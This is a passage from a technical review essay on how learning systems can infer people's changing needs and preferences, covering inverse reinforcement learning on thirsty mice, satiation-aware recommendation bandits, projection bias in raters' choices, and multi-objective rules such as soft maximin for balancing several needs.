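A change of belief can also look like a change of mode. Zhu and colleagues applied their method to nine thirsty mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly 75 percent of the time, the experimenters moved the water to the other spout. The BIC was reasonable for either two or three modes, and the team chose three because they were easier to interpret. In "exploitation", the mouse stays with a spout that gave water and leaves one that didn't, and it chose correctly 86 percent of the time. In "exploration", it switches spouts whatever happened on the last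 trial, and it chose correctly 56 percent of the time. Exploration appeared mostly just after the water had moved. The mice may have wanted water equally throughout and lost track of where it was. If so, the method again confuses beliefs with values, because it gives each mode its own reward and so treats a change in belief over time as a change in what the mice wanted.

Learning can also be mistaken for exploring. Ke and colleagues assume that the mice acted optimally for whatever they wanted, because the mice had learned the way to the water within the first hour. But a mouse still learning the maze would wander through it, just as a mouse in an explore mode would.

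PRISM finds modes even when no need is changing. Sheng and colleagues ran it on recordings of people steering robot arms, and it separated approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling, which are all stages of a single task. A fixed reward for having the object in the right place could produce all of them, if the state includes whether the gripper is holding the object. Good prediction doesn't require a changing reward either. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) fits recurring pieces of behaviour directly, and calculates a time-varying reward from them only afterwards.

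Even if a mode does reflect thirst, it isn't a set point. In the thirsty mode of Zhu and colleagues, the reward for reaching the port is the same on the first visit as on the tenth, and the model doesn't track how much water the mouse lacks. Suppose a mouse has a 20% chance of leaving the thirsty mode after each drink. It takes five drinks on average, but it stops after one drink a fifth of the time and takes more than ten about 11% of the time. A mouse whose set point is five drinks away takes five. If an experimenter first puts two drinks' worth of water into its stomach, the drive model predicts three more drinks, while the switching model still predicts five on average. PRISM could in principle learn to count drinks, but finding a count in its network would take separate work, and the count would be evidence for a set point only if the mouse also drinks less after getting water some other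 way.

### Why changing rewards are harder to identify

Many fixed rewards fit the same behaviour, and letting the reward change makes this much worse. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the full set of rewards that produce a given time-varying policy $\pi_t$. For any function $\nu_t(s)$ of the time and the state, with $\nu$ equal to zero at the end, the reward

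$$r_t(s,a)=\ln\pi_t(a|s)-\gamma\,E\left[\nu_{t+1}(s')\right]+\nu_t(s)$$

leads to exactly that policy. This is the shaping freedom from the drive-reduction model, except that it is now available separately at every step. In a grid with 25 cells and a fixed reward, the learner has 25 free numbers. If the reward may differ at each of 50 steps, it has 1,250.

These numbers can describe cravings the person doesn't have. Suppose we add 10 to a person's reward for being in the kitchen at noon, whatever they do there, and, with a discount factor of 0.9, subtract 9 from the reward for any action at eleven that takes them there. The two changes cancel in every plan, so the person's behaviour stays the same. But the new reward describes someone who longs to be in the kitchen at noon and dislikes heading there at eleven. Even a complete record of what the person would do at every hour could not rule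 it out.

Researchers have to narrow the choice by assumption, and Shehab and colleagues offer two ways to do so. One is to look for the reward with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each stretch for as long as a single reward can explain it before starting a new one, and they prove that this gives the fewest possible switches. The other is to look for a reward built from the fewest maps, which is close to what Ashwood and colleagues assume. Neither assumption is specific to needs. A drive that falls a little with every drink is neither a small number of constant stretches nor a random walk, so disagreement over whether motivation jumps or drifts may partly result from what the fitting methods allow.

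The other difficulty is the amount of data needed. In a simulation with five true switches, the fewest-switches algorithm found an average of 1.1 from 200,000 trajectories, 3.5 from a million and all five from eight million. The mouse studies had between 200 and 238 trajectories. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the algorithm assumes very little and estimates behaviour separately for every cell and step, and methods that assume more need less data. Ashwood and colleagues recovered two simulated goal maps from about 200 trajectories generated according to their own assumptions. The comparison still shows how heavily inference relies on assumptions when data are scarce.

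A better fit also doesn't guarantee a more useful reward. Shehab and colleagues learned rewards in an open grid and used them to predict behaviour in grids with new obstacles. In a grid with added walls, the drifting-weights method scored −1.35 and a single constant reward scored −1.32, against −1.25 for the true reward. In a grid with sticky cells, the order reversed, with drifting weights at −1.28 and the constant reward at −1.33. The constant-reward method had the advantage of being given the true goal maps. Still, a value learner needs its reward mainly for new situations, where the more flexible reward sometimes predicted behaviour less well.

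### Measurements and interventions

The labyrinth analyses used existing recordings, so they could not test the effect of changing a mouse's thirst. Fairly simple experiments would distinguish between the explanations for why a mouse leaves the port.

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| It is less thirsty | Put water into its stomach before it enters the maze | It makes fewer trips to the port |
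| The port is empty | Shorten the 90-second wait | It stays and drinks again |
| It is tired | Have it run on a wheel first, then replace the water it lost | It goes home sooner |
| It doesn't know when the water will return | Sound a tone whenever the port refills | It comes back at the tone |

More than one explanation could be right, and an experimenter could measure how much each contributes by varying them independently. The stomach test is the most useful for detecting a set point, because water helped satisfy the thirst of McFarland's animals even when it bypassed the mouth.

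Brain recordings provide a weaker check. Ke and colleagues also fitted SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena while the experimenters recorded dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. They found five modes, and the correlation between inferred reward and dopamine ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 across them. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of around 0.3 on the same dataset. Even a correlation of 0.48 leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained. A mouse's dopamine signal can change because it is less thirsty or because it expects less water, so it isn't a reliable measure of need. Weighing the mouse, or recording how much it drinks on each visit, would measure need more directly.

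Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) show in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some parts of a reward can't be inferred from behaviour in a given environment, however long one watches, but can be inferred from behaviour in another. Their algorithm picks the environments that should reveal the most about the reward. With 100 simulated mazes to choose from, a version that chose actively from the start did as well with 20 trajectories as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes with no reachable goal, where an agent that wanders evenly reveals that it has no preference among the ordinary cells.

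Villin and colleagues assume the agent's reward stays the same from maze to maze. If a mouse gets less thirsty over the night, a change in its behaviour between the first maze and the fifth could come from either the maze or the thirst. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to bring the mouse to the same level of thirst before each new maze, and then vary its thirst in a single maze.

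The household assistant has the same problem when someone leaves the kitchen after one cup of coffee. They may have had enough, or the pot may be empty. A learner with a hidden mode can predict their leaving equally well in both cases, but if the pot is empty, the person would like the assistant to make more coffee. The assistant can find out which case it is by refilling the pot.

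## Learning from choices and ratings made in passing states

A music service can run tests like this repeatedly, because it chooses the next song and sees how the listener responds. Listeners enjoy many songs less with repetition, then enjoy them again after a break. A service that ignores this can't tell whether a listener dislikes a song or has heard it too often recently.

Machine learning researchers often treat recommendation as a multi-armed bandit problem. At each step, the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and gets a reward. In the classic version, each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, so the learner tries to find the best arm and then keeps picking it. If the arms are songs, it ends up playing the listener's favourite over and over.

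### Songs that wear out and recover

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let enjoyment fall with exposure and bounce back. Once someone has had an item for the first time, its satiation level $s_t$ follows the rule

$$s_t=\gamma\,(s_{t-1}+u_{t-1})+z_{t-1}, \qquad \text{reward}_t=b-\lambda s_t$$

Here $u_{t-1}$ is 1 if the person had the item at the previous step and 0 otherwise, and $z$ is random noise. $b$ is how much the person enjoys the item when not satiated, and $\lambda$ measures how much satiation reduces that enjoyment. $\gamma$ is the share of satiation that carries over from one step to the next, not a discount factor. Each item has its own $b$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.

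For a song with $b=3$, $\lambda=3$, $\gamma=0.5$ and no noise, four plays in a row are worth 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. If the service then skips the song for one turn, the next play is worth 1.59. After five skipped turns, it is worth 2.91, nearly as much as the first play.

This model has satiation but no set point. The reward drops by less with each play and approaches a floor of $b-\lambda\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero for this song. In the squared-drive model, each drink was worth 2 less than the one before, and the reward kept falling past the set point with no floor. The satiation level counts only what the service has played, so a listener who heard the song twice at the gym is more tired of it than the model predicts.

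If all the songs have the same parameters and there is no noise, the best plan is to play them in rotation. Any two plays of the same song $i$ steps apart reduce total enjoyment by $\lambda\gamma^i$, so spacing them out reduces the loss. A greedy learner, which always picks the most enjoyable song at the moment, does this automatically.

When the songs differ, a greedy learner can miss the highest total. Suppose two songs both have $\lambda=8$ and $\gamma=0.5$, and the favourite is worth 15 when fresh and the other 8. Over four turns, the greedy learner plays the favourite three times, for 15, 11 and 9, and then gets 8 from either song, for a total of 43. Playing the other song third and the favourite fourth gives 15, 11, 8 and 12, for a total of 46, because the favourite recovers during the break.

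A service doesn't know these parameters in advance. Leqi and colleagues propose an algorithm called Explore-Estimate-Plan:

1. Explore: play each song many times in a row. The first play reveals $b$, and the drop from that first reward at each later play is $x=\lambda s$.
2. Estimate: successive drops satisfy $x_{j+1}=\gamma x_j+\lambda\gamma$ plus noise, so fit a straight line that predicts each drop from the one before. The slope is $\gamma$, and the intercept divided by the slope is $\lambda$.
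3. Plan: use the estimates to find the best schedule for the next $w$ turns, play it, and plan again.

For the first song above, the drops are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Plotting each drop against the previous one gives a line with slope 0.5 and intercept 1.5, which recovers $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=3$. Planning only a few turns ahead reduces the total reward only slightly. In a test with five items and 30 turns, finding the best complete schedule took 1,610 seconds, while planning in windows of up to 15 turns took less than two seconds and produced a similar total.

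The algorithm's regret is the amount by which its total reward falls short of a benchmark. With $K$ items and a long enough horizon of $T$ turns, regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than $K^{1/2}\,T^{2/3}\log T$, so the average shortfall per turn shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. Ignoring the logarithm, a horizon a thousand times longer cuts the bound on this average by a factor of ten.

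The benchmark is lenient, though, because it is the best schedule for each window of $w$ turns given the satiation the learner has already caused. A learner that has tired the listener of every song is compared only with the best schedule for that tired listener. The exploration phase is also unpleasant for the listener. With five songs and 1,000 turns, it lasts about 100 turns, and the service plays each song around 20 times in a row. Leqi and colleagues also consider rotating through the songs during exploration, which would be easier to sit through. With either method, the estimates treat each reward as an exact measure of enjoyment, but clicks and star ratings are inexact.

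The model also assumes that exposure never makes people like something more, though Leqi and colleagues mention brand loyalty as a case where it does. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, study users whose probability of choosing each item on a menu depends on a memory of their past choices. Older choices count for less in this memory, much as older plays count for less in the satiation level. But some of their main results require, roughly, that liking grows with familiarity. A learner that assumes this and one that assumes satiation could keep almost the same running count of what someone has heard and draw opposite conclusions about what to play next.

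### A test with comics

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's preferences stay fixed during a session of recommendations. The researchers recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks. Of the 360 who finished, 316 passed the attention checks. Each of them read 50 comics in under half an hour and rated each one from 1 to 9.

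In the main comparison, 78 of these people read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series. The series rotated for 40 of them, while the other 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. If enjoyment of a series didn't depend on what came before, both groups should have given it about the same average rating.

The rotation group rated the liberal political cartoons 0.57 points higher, the conservative ones 0.45 higher and a family strip 0.29 higher. Ratings of an office strip and a gag strip showed no clear difference.

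The averages combine two groups that responded in opposite ways. People who read comics less than daily rated every series between 0.55 and 1.48 points higher in rotation, while daily readers rated every series between 0.39 and 0.69 points higher when it came in a block. Satiation fits the less frequent readers, but the daily readers' pattern looks more like people growing more interested in a series as they read it, which a rebounding bandit can't represent.

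I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, because there were only 17 daily readers in one group and 16 in the other.

The published confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because Leqi and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual ratings, which treats ten ratings from one person as independent. In the block order, one series comes last, when everyone has already read 40 comics, so general boredom could lower its ratings even if nobody tired of that series in particular. The test is decent evidence that preferences aren't fixed, but it doesn't establish that satiation changed them.

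### What averaging does to a reward model

The comparisons used to train a reward model rarely include the rater's state. The model therefore has the same error as a household assistant that leaves hunger out, and what it learns depends on how many raters happened to be hungry. Suppose raters choose between a meal and a walk, and prefer the meal by 2 in log-odds when hungry and the walk by 2 when full. Then 88% of hungry raters and 12% of full raters pick the meal, as with the sandwich offers.

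If half the raters are hungry and half are full, the model learns indifference, though none of the raters is indifferent. If 80% are hungry, the fitted difference is about +1, which is too low for hungry people and has the wrong sign for full people.

The error can spread to choices that have nothing to do with food. Suppose people always like a walk and a film equally, and soup's reward is 2 higher than either when they are hungry and 2 lower when they are full. A developer collects comparisons of soup with the walk before lunch, soup with the film after lunch, and the walk with the film at any time, in equal numbers. The best-fitting rewards put soup 0.54 above the walk and the film 0.54 above soup. The model then predicts that 75% of people prefer the film to the walk, although the raters split evenly between them. Collecting every pair equally often in both conditions would remove this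 error, but the model would still learn that people are indifferent between soup and the other two.

March and Gluth (2024) measured such a swing in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*. They had 70 people make choices between a tastier food and a healthier one, once while hungry and once after a protein shake. Being full lowered the log-odds of choosing the tastier food by about 0.2, a twentieth of the swing in the example. The effect was markedly stronger when March and Gluth compared foods by calories or by how much people wanted them.

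But both options in their experiment were food. Hunger makes both more attractive, and the shared increase cancels out when they are compared. Hunger should matter much more in a choice between eating and going for a walk. By the same reasoning, a hungry annotator who compares two explanations of photosynthesis would probably pick the same one after lunch. Averaging over hunger is therefore a bigger problem for a household assistant than for a chatbot. Other states may still matter for a chatbot, since a tired annotator may well prefer the shorter explanation.

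### Asking people what they will want

A developer could try to avoid all this by asking people about the future. Someone who has just eaten knows that they will be hungry by evening, and can say so. The trouble is that people usually get the direction of the change right and underestimate its size. In 2003, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, named this projection bias and modelled the prediction as a weighted average:

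$$\tilde u(c,s\,|\,s')=(1-\alpha)\,u(c,s)+\alpha\,u(c,s')$$

The person is now in state $s'$ and is predicting how much they will enjoy $c$ in state $s$. With $\alpha=0$ they predict correctly, and with $\alpha=1$ they expect to feel exactly as they do now. The meal is worth +2 to a hungry person and −2 to a full one, so with $\alpha=0.4$ a hungry person predicts that it will be worth −0.4 when they are full. Above $\alpha=0.5$, they would wrongly predict a positive value.

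The neatest evidence comes from an experiment with snacks. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, visited 200 employees at banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam and offered each a free snack for the following week. The choice was between fruit and junk food such as crisps or a Mars bar. They approached people either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, and promised delivery at one of those two times. These are the shares who chose junk food:

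| | Delivery late in the afternoon (hungry) | Delivery after lunch (full) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing late in the afternoon (hungry) | 78% | 42% |
| Choosing after lunch (full) | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, since each row falls from left to right, but their present hunger also affected their choices, and it shouldn't have. Loewenstein and colleagues treat the people who were in the same condition both times as showing their true preferences. On that reading, $\alpha$ is about 0.3 for hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full, and 0.4 for full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry. The two matched groups also show the averaging error in real data. Their choices correspond to +1.27 and −1.05 in log-odds, and pooling them gives 0.08, so a reward model would learn that office workers have almost no preference between a Mars bar and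 an apple.

A week later, Read and van Leeuwen brought the snacks and let everyone choose again. Most people who had picked fruit switched to junk food, and almost nobody switched the other way. When it was time to eat, about 90% of the hungry people and 76% of the full ones took junk food. So the reversal between hungry and full people appeared only in the choices they made a week ahead.

Projection bias can't explain that switch. People who were hungry on both occasions knew what hunger felt like when they first chose, yet most of the few who had picked fruit changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people demand self-control from their future selves but not from their present ones. A model trained on the advance choices offers fruit after lunch, while one trained on the immediate choices offers chocolate all day. We can't tell from the data which is right, as with Alice and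 her fast food. The experiment also used the time of day as a stand-in for hunger, and people late in the afternoon may be tired or bored as well as hungry.

A learner that knew $\alpha$ and the person's present state could undo the bias by solving the formula for $u(c,s)$. In the example with $\alpha=0.4$, a prediction of −0.4 from a hungry person becomes $(-0.4-0.4\times2)/0.6=-2$, the correct value. But Loewenstein and colleagues warn that a single $\alpha$ for every kind of state is too restrictive. People sometimes make the opposite error, too. Read and van Leeuwen cite Kahneman and Snell, who found that people greatly overestimated how tired they would get of music and food they had repeatedly. A music service that asked its listeners how much variety they wanted might therefore give them too much.

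Lasting changes are no easier to predict. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people without kidney disease guessed that life on dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rated it 0.56. Later work suggests that much of this gap arises because people underestimate how far they would adapt. Asking people what level of health, income or company would be enough for them in ten years is therefore a poor way to learn how their set points will shift.

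### Telling the reward model more

The direct remedy is to record the rater's condition along with the answer. A developer could ask when the rater last ate and slept, and let the reward depend on that. Raters would then have to tell their employer a good deal about their bodies. The developer might also need much more data. Five needs with two levels each make 32 combinations, and a model that learned each one separately would need comparisons in all of them. A drive model needs far fewer comparisons because it assumes one formula for every combination. This is a practical argument for the homeostatic human model if the formula is roughly right.

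Without such records, repeated questions can help. If half of the raters choosing between the meal and the walk are hungry, one answer from each gives the same even split as indifference would. If each rater instead answers two questions of this kind in one sitting, indifferent raters would give matching answers half the time, while raters who are either hungry or full match 79% of the time. The developer can tell from the higher rate that the group is divided, but not why, because people with permanently different tastes would match just as often. To separate passing states from lasting tastes, the developer has to ask the same people again on another day.

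Most work on personalised reward models accounts for differences between people but not for changes in one person's state. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses a related averaging problem, in which one model fitted to many people's conflicting preferences leans towards the majority. It argues that the common fix of putting a user's past comparisons in the prompt captures their preferences too weakly, and instead adjusts a small set of the model's weights for each user as it processes their comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) gives each user their own weights on a shared set of reward functions. It assumes that a user's preferences stay the same, and acknowledges that existing benchmarks mostly contain static snapshots, so researchers can't easily test models of changing preferences. A model of this kind could learn that Ana likes soup more than Ben does without taking into account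 when either of them last ate.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) comes closer to the problem because it accounts for how one person's preferences can shift with context. Its model infers the current reward from a few comparisons. Yes-or-no choices alone are not enough to identify the reward, so the model also uses response times. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response times give information about the strength of a preference that the choices don't.

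In March and Gluth's experiment, people choosing between two foods were slowest when the foods were about equally tasty, but how much the foods differed in healthiness did not affect their speed. A learner that inferred strength of preference from response times could therefore detect how much people care about taste and miss how much they care about health.

Other methods give recent evidence more weight. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method for rewards that drift over time, in which older comparisons count for exponentially less. Its regret stays bounded, while standard direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, gets worse as preferences drift. Favouring recent data suits a taste in music that changes over several years, but it suits hunger badly. At noon today, the best evidence about what a person wants for lunch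 is what they wanted at noon yesterday, but a learner that favours recent data will give more weight to what they refused after breakfast.

A similar mistake could affect assistants that keep notes about their users. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent with an explicit memory of a user's preferences, which it updates from feedback, for example when the user's favourite drink changes. If someone turns down coffee at four, the agent has to decide whether they no longer like coffee or have already had three cups. It should overwrite the old entry only in the first case.

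*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting judgments at several times. People who rate an answer as soon as they read it don't yet know whether the advice worked, so their ratings can be incomplete or misleading. A later rating can take the consequences into account, but it depends on memory. In the comics study, people were right about 90% of the time when identifying which comics they had read, but only 58 to 77% of the time when asked whether they had rated a particular comic 5 or higher, depending on how the comics had been chosen. People also judged whole sessions differently from single comics. Those who picked the next series themselves were the most likely to feel that the session suited their taste (81%), although two of the algorithms earned higher total ratings. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of judgment.

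### How often is too often

Henry and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to learn how often they can repeat an act before it does harm. Their hormetic proposal is named for hormesis, a pattern in which small doses help and large ones hurt, and it treats each repetition as a dose. It relies on Solomon and Corbit's opponent-process theory, in which a pleasant experience brings a quick burst of pleasure and then a weaker, longer low. Someone who repeats the experience before the low has passed starts from a worse mood each time, and the lows add up.

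In the simulation, the pleasure clears with a half-life of about 35 minutes and the low with a half-life of nearly three hours. If someone repeats the act at a steady rate of $f$ times a minute, their average mood settles at

$$H(f)=\frac{(f/0.02)^2}{1+(f/0.02)^2}-\frac{3\,(f/0.004)^2}{E^2+(f/0.004)^2}$$

The first term is the pleasure and the second is the low. The number $E$ sets how much has to build up before the low reaches half its full strength. With $E=12.4$, one paperclip every 67 minutes gives $0.36-0.25=0.11$, the highest value possible. One every 40 minutes gives zero, and one every 20 minutes gives $0.86-1.51=-0.65$.

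Henry and colleagues report the same best rate, 0.015 clips a minute, and the same limit, 0.025. But they print $E=9.2$ for this case, and the formula then gives a best rate of 0.006 and a limit of 0.009. They print 12.4 for a second case, in which an office needs a single batch of clips (the best number is five and the limit twelve), so they may have swapped the two values. Either way, lowering $E$ by a quarter cuts the permitted rate by almost two thirds. The limit is also less strict than it sounds, because at that rate the person is no better off than with no paperclips at all, and every increase beyond 0.015 has already made them worse off.

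Henry and colleagues set these limits in the simulation by hand rather than learning them from people. They imagined an office of ten people that needs about one paperclip an hour, and adjusted $E$ until the curve peaked at that rate. To get real values, they suggest prompting people to report their mood throughout the day. A system would store the parameters for a few acts that humans have rated, estimate those of a new act from similar ones, and ask a person when there are no similar acts. They acknowledge that acts that differ only in context could be hard to tell apart, and that the model assumes a constant rate of repetition.

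Some wants behave roughly this way. Henry and colleagues cite a study by Hartmann in which golfers valued another round less if they had played recently, but its value recovered after a while. But the model, like the rebounding bandit, tracks repetitions rather than needs. An assistant that used it to decide when to offer sandwiches would consider only how many it had served and how long ago. It would wait the same number of hours before offering another, whether the person had spent them at a desk, on a long run or at a wedding lunch.

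## Combining several needs into one decision

An assistant that knew exactly how hungry someone was would still have to weigh food against sleep, company and their other needs. The simplest method is to give each good a weight and add up the results, but this lets plenty of one good make up for having none of another, even though extra food can't replace water.

Suppose a person needs 5 units each of food and water by evening, and the assistant can provide 8 units of food, 8 units of water, or 4 units of each. In a weighted sum with equal weights, all three options tie. If food has more weight, the food-only option wins, and if water has more weight, the water-only option wins, so no set of weights makes 4 units of each the single best option. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note more generally that a weighted sum can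 find only some of the Pareto-optimal options, meaning those for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

The table scores the two bundles under five rules, with $f$ for food and $w$ for water. Higher scores are better.

| Rule | Score | (8, 0) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | $f+w$ | 8 | 8 |
| Squared deviation from set points | $-(f-5)^2-(w-5)^2$ | −34 | −2 |
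| Square-root utility | $\sqrt f+\sqrt w$ | 2.8 | 4 |
| Thresholded order, food first | $\min(f,5)$, with $w$ to break ties | 5 | 4 |
| Soft maximin | $u(f-5)+u(w-5)$, with $u$ defined below | −146 | −3.4 |

### Where the simpler rules go wrong

Squared deviation ranks bundles exactly as the drive formula does when both of its exponents are 2. It handles two needs well, but with more needs, many small shortages can outweigh a severe one. Suppose a person has eleven needs, each with a set point of 5. Having no water and enough of everything else gives a total squared deviation of 25. Having enough water but being 1.6 units short of each of the other ten gives 25.6, so choosing the smaller total would leave the person without water. Squared deviation also treats three glasses too many the same as three too few, unless excess and shortage have separate penalties.

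The square root is a concave utility, so it has diminishing returns. Adding the square roots of the amounts of each good favours balance only up to a point, since 17 units of food and no water score 4.1, while 4 units of each score 4. A logarithm would prevent this, because it falls to minus infinity as a good runs out. But that makes running out of any one good infinitely bad, so an evening without company counts the same as a day without water. Neither function has a level that counts as enough, so both reward the assistant for serving a tenth meal.

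Thresholded lexicographic ordering puts the needs in order of importance and gives each a threshold, except the last. To compare two options, it first cuts every value above its threshold down to the threshold. It then compares the options on the most important need, and moves to the next only if they tie. Formally, with thresholds $\tau_i$ and $K$ objectives, it compares the lists

$$\big(\min(v_1,\tau_1),\ \dots,\ \min(v_{K-1},\tau_{K-1}),\ v_K\big)$$

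in the way a dictionary orders words. In the table, it picks (8, 0) because food comes first. With water first, it would pick (4, 4). The order is absolute below the threshold, so with food first, 5 units of food and no water beat 4.9 units of food and any amount of water.

The rule makes most sense when one objective should take priority over the others. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, studied it as a way to keep agents from causing harmful side effects while doing a task. The agent first keeps side effects within a threshold, then does the task as well as it can.

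Learning to follow such an order is harder than stating it. The usual method adapts Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward $Q_i(s,a)$ for objective $i$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$. In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the learner caps each estimate at a threshold, $\min(\tau_i,Q_i)$, keeps the actions that score best on the first objective, and chooses among those by the second. Tercan and Prabhu found that this method fails in a simple maze where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles on the way.

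If the goal is worth 1, the threshold is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, then the last step before the goal has a value of 1, the step before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. The first objective therefore falls short of its threshold until the last step, and the agent takes the shortest route across the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action has a value of 1 because the agent can still reach the goal later, so it can avoid the bad tiles forever and never arrive. Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly, in a direction that improves the current objective without harming the more important ones. In a larger maze of this kind, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time.

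### Soft maximin

A maximin rule ranks each option by its worst result for any need. This protects every need, but with many needs it can stop an agent from acting. If a dinner has an independent 10% chance of slightly setting back each of 30 needs, the chance that it sets back none of them is 4%. Doing nothing sets back none, so the rule usually chooses that. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, call this decision paralysis. They suggest that the agent ask a human whenever the cautious rule rules out an action that a plain sum would choose and no other usable plan remains.

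Their own rules make large losses count heavily without ignoring gains. The most successful, split-function exp-log loss aversion or SFELLA, adds up the following utility over all objectives:

$$u(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & \text{if } x>0\\ 1-e^{-x} & \text{if } x\le 0\end{cases}$$

A gain of 5 adds 1.8 to the total, while a loss of 5 subtracts 147. The two halves of the curve meet at zero with the same slope, so small gains and losses of the same size count about equally.

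Smith and colleagues compared it with the thresholded order and a plain sum in four small grid worlds from the work of Vamplew and colleagues. In the two bottle worlds, the agent delivers bottles and may drop one on the way. Dropped bottles break in one world, while in the other the agent can pick them up again. In Doors, it can take a six-move shortcut that leaves doors open, an eight-move route that closes them behind it, or a ten-move detour. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way, and the quick solution pushes it into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it. The agent receives one reward for the task and one for avoiding side effects. The researchers then grade it by a separate score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts heavy penalties for lasting damage. These are the average scores after 5,000 practice episodes, over 100 repetitions:

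| Grid world | Plain sum | Thresholded order | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 |

SFELLA matched the thresholded order in three worlds and made fewer serious mistakes while learning them. In the world with breakable bottles, its average score during practice was 6.5, compared with 1.8 for the thresholded order. The agent using the thresholded order sometimes stalled because, early in training, every way of finishing the task seemed too likely to break a bottle. When the researchers rounded the side-effect values into coarse steps, SFELLA's score fell to 1.4, which supports their view that its smoothness helps it learn.

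Sokoban is the exception. When Smith and colleagues made the side-effect penalty ten times larger, SFELLA scored a perfect 40. When they made it a hundred times smaller, all the rules failed, including the thresholded order. This matters for needs because success depended on how many units of task reward one unit of damage was worth, and none of the rules can determine that. The result also differs between versions of the study. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), a workshop version, reported that SFELLA did as well as the thresholded order in Sokoban during practice.

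Rescaling the units of every need by the same factor can change SFELLA's decisions. A plan that gains 20 units of food and loses 2 of water scores $3.0-6.4=-3.3$, so the agent rejects it. In units ten times as large, the same plan gains 2 and loses 0.2, and it scores $1.1-0.2=+0.9$. A plain sum or squared deviation would rank plans the same way in either unit.

Two further grid worlds come closer to bodily needs. In the first, which Smith and colleagues took from earlier work by Rolf, each step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and drains 0.09 drink, and each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and drains 0.018 food. A step on the gap between them drains a little of both. The total of food and drink rises by 0.01 per step on the food tile and 0.002 on the drink tile, so a plain sum favours staying on the food tile while drink falls without limit. The agent with the plain sum did settle on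 a single resource.

Even ignoring the gap, an agent must spend between 18 and 22 steps on food for every 100 on drink to keep both levels from falling. SFELLA and Rolf's rule, which uses $-e^{-x}$ for both gains and losses, each ended at about 19 steps on food per 100 on drink.

Smith and colleagues then added a tile that yields gold, which never drains away. When each step on it yielded 1.6 gold, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps there and collected about 413 gold, while Rolf's rule spent 40 steps there and collected 64. They count this as a success because SFELLA gave up only about 2 units of food and drink per 1,000 steps. For a body it would be a failure, because even a slow loss eventually kills if it continues. The agent's record of past gains and losses fades by 1% per step, so a loss of 0.002 per step never produces a recorded deficit above 0.2.

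SFELLA has no set point either, since more of anything always raises its score. Smith and colleagues also tried squaring the shortfall on the side-effect objective, which does fit set points. This rule did badly, but the test was unfair because the rule needs a level, such as how far the temperature is from its target, and the scores in these worlds measured changes. Putting a box back earns +1 and moving it earns −1, and squaring turns both into the same penalty.

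### Averages or outcomes

When results are uncertain, the assistant also has to choose how to apply the formula. It can score the expected amount of each good, or score each possible outcome and then take the expectation of those scores. Both methods give the same answer for a weighted sum, but they can give very different answers for the other rules.

Suppose a person needs 5 units each of food and water, and a delivery brings either 8 units of food and no water or 8 units of water and no food, with equal chances. The expected amounts are 4 of each, which gives a total squared deviation of 2 from the target. But each possible outcome has a squared deviation of 34, so the expected squared deviation is 34. Another delivery always brings 3.9 of each, with a squared deviation of 2.4. An assistant that scores expected amounts picks the gamble over the certain delivery, although the gamble always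 leaves the person without food or without water.

Scoring the averages is reasonable if deliveries come every day and the goods keep, because the pantry evens them out, but it is wrong for needs that someone has to meet today. An assistant can also discard the better option before it applies any formula, if it first removes everything that looks worse on average. In the example, 3.9 of each is below the average of 4 on both goods, so it would drop off the Pareto front. Röpke and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, show that the Pareto front can leave out policies that are optimal for someone who maximizes expected utility. They propose keeping a larger set of policies, chosen by comparing whole distributions of outcomes.

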